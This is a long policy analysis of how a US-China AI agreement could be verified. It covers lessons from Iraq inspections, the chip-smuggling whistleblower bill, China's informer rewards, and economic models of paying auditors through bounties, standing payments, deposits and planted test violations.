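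Managed access, in which the host covers or closes off whatever the inspection doesn't need, works when secrets and possible violations are in different places, but in Iraq they were often in the same place. Iraq tried to restrict visits to "sensitive" and presidential sites, and UNMOVIC accepts that some of Iraq's protests seemed legitimate, at least on the surface. But the same security units protected the president and hid the weapons, so any limit on access that protected him could also protect the weapons. UNMOVIC also blames the original mandate, which let inspectors go anywhere but told them to respect Iraq's sovereignty, so each side could cite the part it preferred.

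Rules on data can allow wide access while restricting what leaves the country and who may use it. Such rules would have directly addressed the United States' practice of keeping part of the radio recordings. But they can't prevent the use of a secret channel unless someone can detect it, so the host needs to see everything the monitoring equipment transmits.

A right to object lets the host country complain without barring inspectors. Amorim's panel suggested that a reformed commission might consider Iraq's complaints about how inspectors behaved. The plan for UNMOVIC gave its commissioners the job of reviewing and advising but did not mention complaints. Iraq could still protest to the Security Council, but the United States, which it was accusing, had a veto there.

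This gap may be common. In 2026 a team at an AI safety hackathon scored 128 arms-control agreements from a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre on the power to monitor, the burden of complying and the ability to challenge a finding. The first two scores rose almost together, while the ability to challenge lagged behind both. Agreements between two parties tended to have stronger powers to inspect, while those with many members offered more consultation.

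The result is a useful hypothesis that still needs to be established. A hackathon leaves coders little time to check one another's judgements. The team also found that strict verification is rare, so the pattern for the most intrusive agreements may rest on a few cases. Counting written provisions can't show whether anyone used them or which countries bore the burden. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty looks mild by this measure, as a member of the team admitted, although it subjects most countries to inspections and leaves the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear powers largely unchecked.

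The INF Treaty is a counterexample, because it combined intrusive inspections with reports that both sides signed and a commission for disputes. An AI agreement could copy this arrangement, and would need to, because the United States and China could each block a complaint in the Security Council. It could also require inspections to continue while the commission considered a complaint, so that the host could not delay them by objecting. The commission could then publish separate findings on the inspectors' conduct and the host's compliance.

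## Cash rewards for reporting chip smuggling

Insiders can reveal what inspectors and instruments miss. A warehouse worker in Malaysia may know that a crate of AI chips will be shipped on to China, which neither a satellite nor a location signal could show. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill before the US Congress, would pay insiders to report this kind of information to the Commerce Department.

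The department's export-control bureau, BIS, needs the help. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than 2.9 million pieces of AI chips for Huawei, which had ordered them through front companies. According to the *Issue Brief* from IAPS, a think tank that supports the Act, this became known only when an independent firm took a Huawei chip apart. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) reported that BIS had one officer to investigate violations in all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

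### What the Act would pay for

The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026), in the version the US Senate passed, requires an informer to provide "original information". This information must come from the informer's own knowledge or analysis, be new to the Commerce Department, and not come solely from the news or official proceedings. The informer must also volunteer it before any official asks. Informers don't have to be American. If the information leads to a fine, they can receive between 10 and 30 percent of the money the government collects. The fines go into a fund that pays for the awards and the programme's costs.

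Suppose a company smuggles 1,000 chips worth $25,000 each, or $25 million in all. BIS can fine it up to twice the value of the transaction, which is $50 million. If BIS collects the whole fine, the informer gets between $5 million and $15 million. The award falls to between $400,000 and $1.2 million if the company pays $4 million and then collapses, and to nothing if the company has already disappeared.

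The text that Representative Thomas Kean offered in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026 differs in several ways.

| | Senate text, May 2026 | House text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fines that can earn an award | Any | Only those above $1 million |
| Is the award guaranteed? | No, the Commerce Secretary "may" pay | Yes, the Secretary "shall" pay |
| Must the informer swear that the tip is true? | Yes, to receive an award | No |
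| Progress reports to the informer | At least every 90 days | After 60 days, then at least every 180 |
| Money left in the fund each year | Goes to the Treasury, except what pending awards need | Fund keeps at least $100 million |

The guarantee matters because an informer risks a career long before anyone decides on a payment.

Both texts allow anonymous reports, including through a lawyer, but the department may require a name before it pays. Employers may not dismiss, demote or harass an informer. A court can order the employer to reinstate the informer and pay double the lost wages. People who knowingly report something false lose this protection.

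US government employees can't claim awards for doing their jobs, and individuals on certain US blacklists can't claim them at all. Huawei is on a blacklist, but an engineer there would still qualify unless the engineer was also listed by name. Compliance staff, auditors and some executives normally can't claim for what they learn at work unless the company is obstructing an investigation, a report is needed to prevent serious financial harm, or 120 days have passed since they told their superiors.

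The Act also bars awards for information the informer obtained through a crime, but IAPS points out that the same exceptions apply. The wording, probably by mistake, would let someone who hacked an employer's files tell a supervisor, wait 120 days and claim an award.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a House version by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April 2026, according to wtfvote.us' tracking page, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate passed its text unanimously on 20 May. The House received the Senate text the next day and held it without sending it to a committee, according to Congress Docket's tracking page, also titled *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. Kean then offered the June text as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

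The Act has not become law. Shepardson and Freifeld describe three chip measures in the defence bill's December text, none of which rewards informers, though the bill is more than 4,000 pages long and may contain other chip measures. If Congress doesn't pass the Act before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Evidence from financial regulation

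The Act copies a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The programme's best-known cases exposed large frauds that insiders understood far better than regulators did. For example, Merrill Lynch, a brokerage, had used billions of dollars of its customers' money for its own trading. After insiders reported this, the firm paid $415 million to settle in 2016, and the SEC later awarded three of the insiders a combined $83 million.

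By mid-2025 the SEC had awarded whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion, according to Grunewald. No award can exceed 30 percent of the penalty, so the penalties must have totaled at least $7.3 billion. Regulators might have collected some of that money without whistleblowers, since they would have discovered some of the violations themselves.

The number of tips is a poor measure of their quality. In the year to September 2024, the SEC received almost 25,000 tips, but two people sent more than 14,000 of them. The SEC awarded about $255 million to 47 people that year, mostly for older tips. A true tip may earn nothing because it concerns a small violation or one that the SEC already knew about.

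In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos tested whether cash attracts worthless claims under the False Claims Act, an American law that lets informers sue companies for defrauding the government and keep part of the proceeds. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits. The government joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in a settlement. Both shares should have fallen if the extra lawsuits had mostly been worthless. But a lawsuit normally requires a lawyer willing to take the case, which screens out many weak claims, while anyone can submit a tip through an online form.

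In a laboratory experiment reported in *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2020), Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider found that protection from dismissal led to more reports, both true and false, when it was easy to obtain. The false reports made prosecutors less willing to investigate. Requiring informers to have evidence reduced the problem. The Act's protection is easy to obtain, since it covers anyone who didn't know that a report was false. However, the experiment didn't test the effect of cash rewards.

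The SEC programme doesn't seem to have stopped employees from raising problems at work. IAPS reports that three-quarters of the programme's informers in the 2021 financial year had first tried internal channels. Grunewald adds that research suggests the programme has reduced fraud in financial reports and deterred insider trading, but says its effect on lawbreaking is understudied.

The SEC can usually collect its fines because it mostly deals with companies that have money and do business in the United States. But BIS may need a foreign government's help to fine the small resellers that smuggle many of the chips, and those resellers may be unable to pay. Supporters answer that large companies such as TSMC and American server manufacturers have too much at stake in the United States to ignore a fine. That is true, but the Act would still offer the least to employees of the shell companies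 that do much of the smuggling.

The Act could address this by offering rewards for seized chips as well as for fines. Its stated purpose includes rewarding tips that lead to forfeited property, but its section on awards mentions only fines, so an informer who helped officials seize a shipment in time might earn nothing. In 2025 an anonymous tip led to three arrests in Singapore over servers worth $390 million. The Act would not reward a tip like that unless it also led to an American fine.

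### How people could abuse the rewards

A dishonest informer could invent a violation. The Senate's main safeguard is to require anyone seeking an award to swear to their information under penalty of perjury. BIS also may investigate only reports it judges credible, and it can ban people who repeatedly send reports that aren't. An invented violation would have to survive an investigation and lead to a fine before it earned anything, so fabrication is a poor way to make money. But prosecutors would struggle to charge a liar in another country, and BIS can't enforce a ban on someone who reports anonymously.

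The oath does even less to stop a competitor, who may not want an award at all. A chip distributor could gain customers just by getting a rival investigated, so its employee could send an anonymous, unsworn tip that was partly true, which is much harder to dismiss than an invented one. BIS could limit the damage by keeping its early inquiries secret, but the rival might still lose sales while BIS held up its exports.

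Informers could also delay reporting so that the fine grows. Suppose a company has smuggled $10 million worth of chips, enough for a $20 million fine. An employee who reports it immediately might get 30 percent, or $6 million. If the employee waits until the company has smuggled $40 million worth, the fine could be $80 million, and even the minimum award of 10 percent would be $8 million.

The Act tells the Commerce Secretary to consider how timely a tip was, but any award must be at least 10 percent of the fine. An employee can therefore earn more by waiting whenever the fine more than triples. The risk that someone else will report first is a better safeguard, since the employee's information would then no longer be original. In this example, waiting is still worthwhile unless that risk exceeds one in four. A lower minimum for late tips would help, because the other $30 million worth of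 chips may already be in China by the time the employee reports.

People who cause a violation could also profit by reporting it. Grunewald argues that staging a violation rarely makes financial sense, because the conspirators would pay a fine of, for example, $10 million to get back between $1 million and $3 million. The exception is an employee who tricks an employer into breaking the rules and then collects the reward without paying the fine. Grunewald knows of no such case in a comparable programme and says that any attempt would help BIS find weaknesses in companies' procedures, but the employer would still have to pay the fine.

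A more likely culprit is a real smuggler who reports the others. The SEC cannot pay anyone convicted of a crime related to the case, but the Act contains no such rule. Under the Senate text the Secretary could refuse to pay a ringleader, while the House text would require an award unless another exclusion applied. A total ban on paying participants would go too far, because junior members of a smuggling ring often have the best evidence, and a ring is harder to run when its members expect betrayal. Congress could exclude organisers and reduce the awards of everyone else who took part.

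The most serious abuse might come from a foreign intelligence service. It could accuse an honest distributor to draw attention away from a real smuggling route, or send a tip to find out what BIS already knew. The required progress reports would make it easier to learn what BIS knew, although the Senate text lets the department leave out sensitive information, including whether an investigation exists. The blacklists would not help much, because a service can use someone who isn't on them.

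It could also flood the system with false tips. If a first review takes two working days, 1,000 false tips would occupy about nine people for a year, and BIS has to complete each review within 60 days. This might take little effort, since two people sent the SEC more than 14,000 tips. BIS could sort tips by their evidence, but a capable intelligence service can forge shipping documents.

After paying the awards, BIS could spend what remained in the fund on other enforcement. IAPS worries that this would encourage BIS to seek unjust penalties, and recommends restricting the money to awards and the programme's core functions.

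### China's rewards for reporting spies

China pays informers as well, but for reporting threats to the state. In June 2022 its Ministry of State Security published national rules with four levels of reward, depending on how much the information helped:

- up to 10,000 yuan
- 10,000 to 30,000 yuan
- 30,000 to 100,000 yuan
- more than 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) for an exceptional contribution

Beijing's city government had started its own scheme in 2017, with rewards of up to 500,000 yuan. Under the national rules, people can report in person, by post, online or through a hotline, anonymously if they wish. They have to identify a suspect or give a specific lead. The information must be new to the authorities, or more detailed than what they have, and must prove useful once officials have checked it. Informers can ask for protection if they or their close relatives are in danger, and the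 authorities can punish people who deliberately make false accusations.

These rewards don't depend on a fine, so an informer has less reason to wait for the offence to grow. The smaller sums also make fabricating a tip less tempting. But the security services decide whether a tip was useful, and outsiders can rarely check an accusation of spying, because China tries such cases largely in secret.

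The American scheme could reward someone for a disclosure that the Chinese scheme rewards others for reporting. An engineer at a Chinese data centre might find smuggled Nvidia chips and send the inventory to BIS. China's Data Security Law forbids people to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official permission. Its Counter-Espionage Law, which China broadened in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security and interests. A colleague who noticed could report the engineer to the Chinese hotline. The United States might then owe the engineer $5 million, and China might pay the colleague a few thousand dollars for helping to arrest the engineer.

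An American could face the reverse problem. A chip company employee who told Chinese officials about a hidden tracking feature would help them check a suspicion they had already raised about Nvidia, but American prosecutors might treat the disclosure as theft of trade secrets. Each government has reasons to protect real secrets, but if one pays the other's citizens to break their own country's laws, the other will see it as recruiting spies, even when the information concerns only smuggling.

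### Hiding who spoke

The protections in the Stop Stealing our Chips Act would help employees in the United States most. Liu Meng-Lin, a Taiwanese compliance officer at a Chinese subsidiary of the German company Siemens, sued Siemens, saying it had punished him for raising concerns about corruption. In 2014 an American appeals court ruled against him because the protection from retaliation in the SEC's programme didn't apply abroad. The Act doesn't state that its own protection applies abroad, so a warehouse worker in Malaysia who was punished for reporting smuggling might have no case.

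Confidentiality has limits too. The department may have to identify an informer to the accused company in public proceedings. It can also share identifying information with foreign police if they give whatever assurances of confidentiality the Secretary considers appropriate. An informer in a country where smugglers bribe the police has good reason to worry about the police learning their identity.

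Even perfect secrecy about names may not protect an informant. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel modelled an authority, a possible wrongdoer and an employee who knows what the wrongdoer has done. The wrongdoer can't see whether the employee has reported anything, but can see whether the authority acts, and threatens to punish the employee if it does. If the authority acts on every tip and never without one, its action shows the wrongdoer that someone talked and, if only one employee knew, who it was. The threat can then keep the employee silent, so a policy of acting on every tip can lead to no tips and no action.

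Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose making the authority's response less predictable. Suppose employees have sent tips about 10 of 100 companies. If BIS investigates exactly those 10, each can be certain that it has an informer. If BIS instead investigates seven of the 10, plus 18 chosen at random from the other 90, only 28 percent of the 25 companies it investigates were the subject of a tip.

Reporting also adds less to the employee's risk. Under the predictable policy, it raises the chance of an investigation, and so of punishment, from zero to 100 percent, compared with 20 to 70 percent under the other policy. The wrongdoer also has to punish more people who said nothing, so it loses useful staff and gives the rest less reason to stay quiet.

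The drawback is that BIS ignores three tips that might be true. The Act wouldn't allow this for credible tips, because it would require BIS to open an investigation into each one. But BIS could still add random inspections. If it investigated all 10 reported companies and inspected 18 others, tips would have prompted about 36 percent of its investigations, so an employer would still have considerable doubt about whether someone had reported it. Routine checks on the locations of exported chips could also help conceal tips, since a missing chip would give BIS another reason to visit.

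A field experiment supports the basic idea. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed garment workers in Bangladesh by telephone about their supervisors. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a fixed share of "no" answers as "yes", so a recorded complaint didn't prove that a worker had made one. Reports of physical and sexual harassment were nearly four times as common as under ordinary questioning. The researchers could still estimate how common harassment was because they knew the share of "no" answers the survey had changed.

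Chip smuggling is a harder case. The added noise hid individual complaints, but an export investigation eventually needs evidence about a particular shipment, and that evidence may point to the only person who had it. A sudden payment of several million dollars could also expose an informer. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model also implies that if BIS receives no tips from a company, the company may be honest or may have frightened its staff.

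### Protection from an informer's own government

A government is more dangerous to a whistleblower than an employer is, because it can search homes, read messages and threaten relatives. This is a problem for Baker and colleagues' six-layer plan for checking an AI agreement, which would give staff a protected way to report violations to inspectors. The host government would need to promise in advance that such reports are legal. China and the United States could each exempt specified disclosures to inspectors from their secrecy and espionage laws, while continuing to punish all other disclosures. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act can't protect whistleblowers from Chinese law, because it is an American law and China hasn't agreed to any exemption.

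The plan also includes interviews with staff, which could help hide informers. If inspectors question many employees in private and choose most of them at random, the host knows who was questioned but not who reported a violation. Inspectors would have to spend a similar amount of time with each employee and wait before acting on what they heard.

The remaining option for people in serious danger is to leave the country. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview people without Iraqi officials present and to take them and their families abroad. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, was reluctant to take people abroad and said that the UN would not abduct anyone or run a defection agency. His caution was reasonable, because a scientist who agreed to go might have left other relatives behind. An AI agreement could offer asylum to informers and their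 families, but a government planning to cheat could choose staff with relatives it could threaten.

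## A model of paying monitors for catches or for vigilance

An informer usually comes across a violation while doing another job, but an auditor has to hire experts and build tools before it can find anything, and has to keep paying for them in years when nobody cheats. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a formal model to compare two ways for a government to pay for this work. Under a bounty incentive, a monitor receives money only when it catches a violation. Under a vigilant incentive, it receives a standing payment, which it loses if the government discovers that it missed a violation. In the model, bounties fail completely, while vigilant incentives work fairly well.

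### The players and the order of moves

The model has one government, 50 AI companies and 50 monitors, which are private firms. Every company must use a monitor. The 2023 version calls the monitors regulators, while the journal version, *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), calls them auditors and renames bounties "Adversarial Incentives". The players move in this order:

1. The government announces how it will pay monitors. It can't tell a good monitor from a bad one, so it has to offer all of them the same terms.
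2. Each monitor chooses to be capable or lax. In the main simulations, a capable monitor catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time. A lax one never does.
3. Companies see what their monitor has chosen, and then decide whether to develop AI safely.
4. Companies race each other for a large prize. An unsafe company moves faster but risks a disaster that would cost it the prize. If a monitor catches it, it has to slow down to half the speed of a safe company.

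Being capable costs a monitor 1 unit more than being lax, partly because it requires skilled staff and good tools. Bova and colleagues also expect companies to pay more to monitors they think will judge them favourably.

A company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when its monitor is capable. The results depend mainly on the third strategy.

Monitoring is most useful when companies would be better off if they were all safe but each is tempted to cut corners. Suppose the prize is large and unsafe companies move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Companies as a group do better by being safe when the risk of disaster is above one third. But each company fears losing to a faster rival, so without monitoring they settle on safety only when the risk is above about 78 percent. Bova and colleagues call the range between these thresholds the "dilemma zone". (Both versions of the paper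 print the inequalities for these thresholds backwards, but the correct direction follows from the payoffs.) The United States and China face a similar problem in the two-state game, where both gain from restraint but each is tempted to race.

### Why bounties produce lax monitors

The main simulations set the payment, g, at 1.2 in both schemes. A monitor's payoff then depends on its own choice and on how companies behave:

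| Companies are | Bounty, capable monitor | Bounty, lax monitor | Vigilant, capable monitor | Vigilant, lax monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the monitor is capable | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row gives the central result. Under a bounty, a monitor that invests spends 1 and deters the companies from behaving unsafely, so it catches nobody and ends up with −1. A lax monitor also catches nobody but spends nothing, so it gets 0. Monitors therefore choose to be lax, and companies respond by being unsafe.

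Under the vigilant incentive, the capable monitor spends the same 1 but keeps its payment of 1.2, because there was no violation to miss, and ends up with 0.2. The government finds out that the lax monitor's companies are unsafe, so that monitor loses its payment and gets 0. Monitors therefore do better by investing.

A larger bounty wouldn't help. A capable monitor that deters every violation never collects the bounty, so its payoff is −1 whether the bounty is 1.2 or 1,200. The government wants deterrence, but a bounty rewards detection, and a monitor that deters well has few violations to detect.

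*Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a paper on law enforcement, credits Mitchell Polinsky with a similar argument from 1980, that enforcers paid for detections will hold back because strong deterrence reduces their income. Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, found that a monopoly is especially tempted to hold back. When many enforcers compete, each ignores its own small effect on the number of offences, and together they spend too much on catching offenders. A single enforcer sees that its work reduces the number of offenders, so it does less. The monopoly case is the relevant one for an AI agreement, which would probably have only one inspectorate.

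The result depends on companies being able to see how good their monitor is. If they couldn't, bounties would do somewhat better. Suppose the bounty is 10 and a capable monitor, which costs 1, catches 60 percent of unsafe companies. The expected bounty covers that cost as long as at least one company in six is unsafe. Below that, monitors stop investing again. So even with secret monitoring and a generous bounty, monitors keep investing only if there is a steady supply of violations. That may be tolerable for speeding, but not for an agreement in which a single violation could decide the race.

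In practice, companies can probably tell a lot about their auditors. A laboratory that spends a week answering an auditor's questions learns whether the auditor understands the answers.

### How large the standing payment has to be

Bova and colleagues derive a general condition for the vigilant incentive to work when companies respond to the monitor's quality:

g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²)

Here g is the government's payment to the monitor for each company it watches. The model sets the monitor's profit before that payment at r_l = 0 if it is lax and r_h = −1 if it is capable. The chance that a lax monitor catches an unsafe company is p_l.

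The condition follows from comparing two payoffs. A capable monitor gets r_h + g. A lax one gets r_l plus the part of the payment it can expect to keep, g × p_l². The payment appears to depend on the square of p_l because companies race in pairs, so a monitor has to catch both unsafe companies to keep its money. If lax monitors never catch anyone, p_l is 0 and the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being capable, which is 1, so a payment of 1.2 is enough.

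If lax monitors sometimes catch unsafe companies by luck, the payment must be higher. If they catch half of them (p_l = 0.5), it must exceed 1.33. With a payment of 1.2, the scheme stops working once lax monitors catch more than about 41 percent. The government can fix this by spending more, but it then gets less for its money, because capable monitors add less to what lax ones already find.

### What happened in the simulations

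The condition assumes that everyone reasons ahead perfectly. Bova and colleagues also simulated monitors and companies that learn by imitation. Each one compares itself with a randomly chosen peer and tends to copy that peer if the peer is doing better. Very occasionally, one tries a random strategy. The researchers then calculated how much time the population spends in each combination of strategies.

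With bounties, the simulations matched the prediction. No monitors invested, and companies in the dilemma zone behaved as if there were no monitoring. Bova and colleagues expect monitors paid this way to overlook new risks, as credit rating agencies did before the 2007–8 financial crisis. With vigilant incentives, monitors were often capable and companies were much safer, but some monitors still lapsed, for two reasons.

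The first is success. When all monitors are capable, a company that is always safe behaves exactly like one that is safe only when a capable monitor is watching. The two do equally well, so companies can drift into always being safe. A lax monitor then keeps its whole payment and gets 1.2, while a capable one gets 0.2, so other monitors copy the lax one. Eventually a company discovers that it can cut corners unnoticed, and unsafe behaviour returns.

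Monitors also give up when companies are unsafe regardless of monitoring. A capable monitor misses 40 percent of violations, so it often loses its payment. Its payoff is −0.57, compared with 0 for a lax monitor. A population that starts with lax monitors and reckless companies can therefore take a long time to improve.

A larger payment would keep more monitors capable, but it can cause what Bova and colleagues call over-regulation, in which monitors slow companies down when the risk is too low to justify it. A very high detection rate can have the same effect. In an example they call purely illustrative, language models carry a disaster risk of around 50 percent, and cutting corners makes development four times as fast. Companies as a group would then do better by cutting corners unless the risk was above 75 percent, so monitoring would mostly do harm.

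That conclusion depends mostly on how the basic model measures welfare. It adds up the companies' payoffs and ignores harm to anyone else. When Bova and colleagues added harm to the public equal to 20 percent of the benefits of getting the technology early, over-regulation largely stopped being a concern. The US-China case is closer to this second version, since much of the danger falls on people in other countries.

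Bova tested several variations in the journal version. Two of them matter for an international agreement.

One variant of the model reduced the number of AI companies from 50 to 10. The companies' behaviour became more erratic, monitors invested less where investment was most needed, and the benefits of monitoring shrank. Reducing the number of monitors to 10 made no difference. The result with fewer companies is more realistic because there are only a few frontier laboratories, though the model's assumption that companies imitate each other also poorly describes how a handful of very large companies make decisions.

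The other variation mixed the two schemes. The system still worked when bounties made up 10 percent of the money, but it collapsed at 20 percent. This was probably because the standing payment became too small, rather than because of the bounty itself. If the total is still 1.2, a 20 percent bounty share leaves a standing payment of 0.96, which doesn't cover the cost of being capable, while a 10 percent share leaves 1.08, which does. A government that paid the full standing amount and added a small bounty might do no harm, at least in this model. However, the model leaves out the possibility that a bounty would give monitors a reason to invent violations.

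### When a false accusation pays

No monitor in the model ever accuses a safe company, but both versions warn in their discussion that a bounty could tempt monitors to fake or exaggerate violations when companies are behaving well. A short calculation shows how large the temptation is.

Suppose a monitor earns b for a report that people believe. If the report is fabricated, there is a chance e that someone exposes it, in which case the monitor gets nothing and pays a penalty F. Fabrication pays when (1 − e)b is greater than eF. To deter it, the penalty must satisfy

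F > b(1 − e)/e.

If the bounty is 10 and one in five fabrications is exposed, the penalty has to exceed 40 to deter fabrication. If only one in twenty is exposed, it has to exceed 190, and if half are exposed, 10 is enough. Exposing more fabrications therefore helps much more than raising the penalty a little, and it also works on monitors that couldn't afford to pay 190.

Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, derived the same condition for police officers and inspectors, and showed that a government can't simply keep rewards low, because low rewards make bribery easier. If an offender faces a $10,000 fine and the inspector earns $100 for reporting the offense, any bribe between those amounts leaves both better off unless they get caught. In one of their examples, the authorities detect 10 percent of bribes and 6 percent of false accusations, and nobody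 can pay a penalty above $10,000. A reward above $638 makes it profitable to frame innocent people, but bribery stops only when the reward reaches $8,000, so no reward prevents both. The best policy in this example is to set the reward at $638 and tolerate bribery.

The gap would be far wider for AI. A company or government about to win the race could offer a monitor much more than any reward for reporting it. A reward large enough to compete with that offer would also make false accusations very attractive.

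Some historical evidence suggests that rewards change what enforcers do. In eighteenth-century England, rewards totalling up to £140 for convicting serious criminals encouraged additional prosecutions, according to Clayton and Shoemaker's *Blood money and the bloody code* (2022). More prosecutions could mean more guilty people caught, more innocent people accused, or both.

Landes and Posner were less worried about deliberate framing. They argued that it is usually a poor investment, because evidence for a true claim costs less to produce than evidence for a false one, which gives an innocent defendant the advantage. This argument is reasonable in an open court but much less convincing for a laboratory that could prove its innocence only by showing a rival its code, model or customers' data. Some innocent parties would rather leave the accusation unanswered, which keeps e low and makes fabrication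 safer.

They also describe enforcers who provoke an offence or let it grow before reporting it. The chip-smuggling rewards carry the same risks. An AI inspector paid according to the size of the violation would have the same reason to let a forbidden training run continue.

A vigilant incentive removes the reward for inventing violations, but it creates a milder bias. Suppose a monitor is unsure whether it has seen a violation, and the truth always comes out later. If it stays silent and there was a violation, it loses its payment of 1.2. If a false alarm costs nothing, it should report every suspicion, however weak. If a false alarm also costs 1.2, it should report only when it thinks a violation is more likely than not. If a false alarm costs 10.8, it should wait until it is 90 percent sure. The two penalties together set the standard of proof, so negotiators who specified only one of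 them would set that standard unintentionally.

### Letting the watched party confess

*Petty Corruption and Citizen Reports* (Angelucci and Russo, 2017) suggests a way around the choice between bribery and false accusation. In its model, an official checks whether a business follows the rules, then grants or refuses a permit. Suppose the permit is worth 100 to the business and an official who misbehaves faces an expected penalty of 20. To stop officials from selling permits to businesses that break the rules, the government has to pay them at least 80 more for a refusal than for an approval. But if it pays more than 20 extra, officials will also refuse businesses that follow the rules, or demand money to approve them, so no payment prevents both problems.

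Their solution is to let a business confess to breaking the rules before the official decides on its permit. The official receives a bonus of 80 if the business confesses, and otherwise gets the same pay for a refusal as for an approval. A business that broke the rules loses nothing by confessing, because the official would refuse the permit anyway, and the government can offer it a small benefit for confessing. A business that followed the rules doesn't confess, so the official gains nothing by refusing it a permit.

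An AI agreement could borrow the idea by rewarding inspectors for violations that the operator admits and paying nothing extra for those it disputes. This would work best for minor breaches, such as an unregistered batch of chips, that the operator could correct and then continue its work. No government would admit to a secret bid for superintelligence in return for a small benefit. In the model, officials also never mistake an honest business for a dishonest one, but inspectors interpreting a data centre's power use will sometimes make that mistake.

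Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, give a reason to test any scheme for rewarding monitors before relying on it. They studied an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution and might take bribes, and found that a higher penalty for corruption can lead to more pollution. This is probably because the hope of a bribe gives the inspector a reason to look for violations, and a higher penalty weakens that incentive. They still concluded that society should wipe out corruption, since bribery is an inefficient way to motivate inspectors.

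### Washington and Beijing have no common paymaster

The vigilant incentive requires someone above the monitor who learns about missed violations, decides whether the monitor should have caught them, and takes the money back. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme needs a separate institution to watch the companies. A national government can provide one. The United States and China have no authority above them to provide one, and either could veto any attempt to use the UN Security Council this way.

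The scheme depends on the chance, m, that this authority discovers a missed violation. In the basic model m is effectively 1. If it is lower, a lax monitor keeps its payment with probability 1 − m, and the payment must exceed 1/m to make investing worthwhile. That means more than 2 if m is one half, and more than 10 if m is one tenth. The payment of 1.2 works only if the authority discovers more than five in six missed violations. No existing body could do that for secret AI projects in both countries.

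Each government could use vigilant incentives for the auditors of its own companies. Bova suggests that domestic auditing could help governments commit to safer AI, provided that others do the same. But the journal version also predicts that large economies won't enforce rules that put them behind their rivals. A government that wanted its companies to win could let an auditor keep its pay after missing a violation. Its rival would then have to monitor how that government treated its auditors, as well as what its companies were building.

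National inspectors need payment less as an incentive because, like the Americans at Votkinsk, they are protecting their own country. But that motive gives them no reason to avoid false accusations, and neutral inspectors wouldn't have it. Payment therefore matters most for neutral inspectors, whom both sides might find easiest to accept.

### Deposits and a joint inspectorate

Two substitutes for a common authority seem worth considering. Neither exists for AI, and the details and figures here are only illustrations.

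The monitor would place a deposit in escrow with a neutral bank before starting work, and would lose the deposit if a panel found that the monitor had missed a violation through neglect. Polinsky and Shavell trace the idea of making enforcers post a bond to a 1974 paper by the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler.

Suppose capable inspection costs a company an extra $20 million a year, and a missed violation has a one in four chance of being discovered. A lax company that misses a violation saves $20 million but loses, on average, a quarter of its deposit, so the deposit has to be above $80 million to deter it. The two governments would also have to pay fees that covered the cost of good work, or no capable company would take the job. The bank should hold the deposit for several years after each inspection, because violations can take that long to surface.

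Even capable monitors miss 40 percent of violations in the model, so before a monitor forfeits its deposit, the panel should check whether it did the work it had promised, not only whether it missed a violation. The forfeited money should go somewhere that benefits neither country, such as a fund for future inspections, because giving it to the country that proved the failure would reward that country for alleging violations.

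The two governments could fund a single inspectorate equally and pay its staff high salaries, with part of the pay deferred for years. Polinsky and Shavell point out that well-paid enforcers have more to lose from corruption. *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct* (Johnsen and Marcus, 2020) applies similar reasoning to police pensions. An inspector who could lose a large deferred payment would have a reason to search carefully and turn down small bribes.

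Deciding when someone should lose that payment is difficult. If American intelligence found a secret Chinese data centre that the inspectors had missed, China would deny that the centre was a violation, and a board with equal votes would split. The governments could agree in advance on a neutral chair with the deciding vote. They could also tie the penalty to physical facts, such as the discovery of an undeclared site with more than a certain number of chips. Each government would have to pay its share several years ahead so that it couldn't punish an unwelcome finding by cutting off the money.

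A deposit or a deferred salary can discipline a company or an inspector but can't deter a superpower. If China or the United States decided to cheat, $80 million would be too little to stop it, and it could offer the monitor far more than that to ignore the violation. Mixed teams would make a bribe riskier, because an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to accept it.

Both arrangements also depend on m, which money alone can't raise. A bank's careless auditor is likely to be found out when the bank fails, but a secret training run might come to light only when the cheat used the finished system, too late for a forfeited deposit to help. The two governments would need to find out how good their monitors were before a real violation took place, for example by secretly arranging violations for them to find.

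## Testing monitors against known answers

A tester who secretly arranges a violation already knows what an honest monitor should report. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010; final version in the American Economic Review, 2012) presents a contract built around this idea. In its first example, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to check every night that the cash in the till matches the bills. She is too busy to check his work. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one every night without counting, and a bonus for reporting no mismatch fails the same way. Paying him the same whatever he reports removes his reason to lie but doesn't give him a reason to count.

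In Rahman's solution, Ann occasionally takes money from the till without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights only if he reports that the till is correct. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

Many organisations already plant violations. Rahman lists American airport security, which projects images of bombs onto baggage screeners' displays, and government investigators who smuggled nuclear material across the US border to test the guards. Some police departments dropped wallets of marked cash near officers to see whether they would hand in the full amount. These cases show that planting is practical, but Rahman's paper doesn't measure how much it improves the monitors' work.

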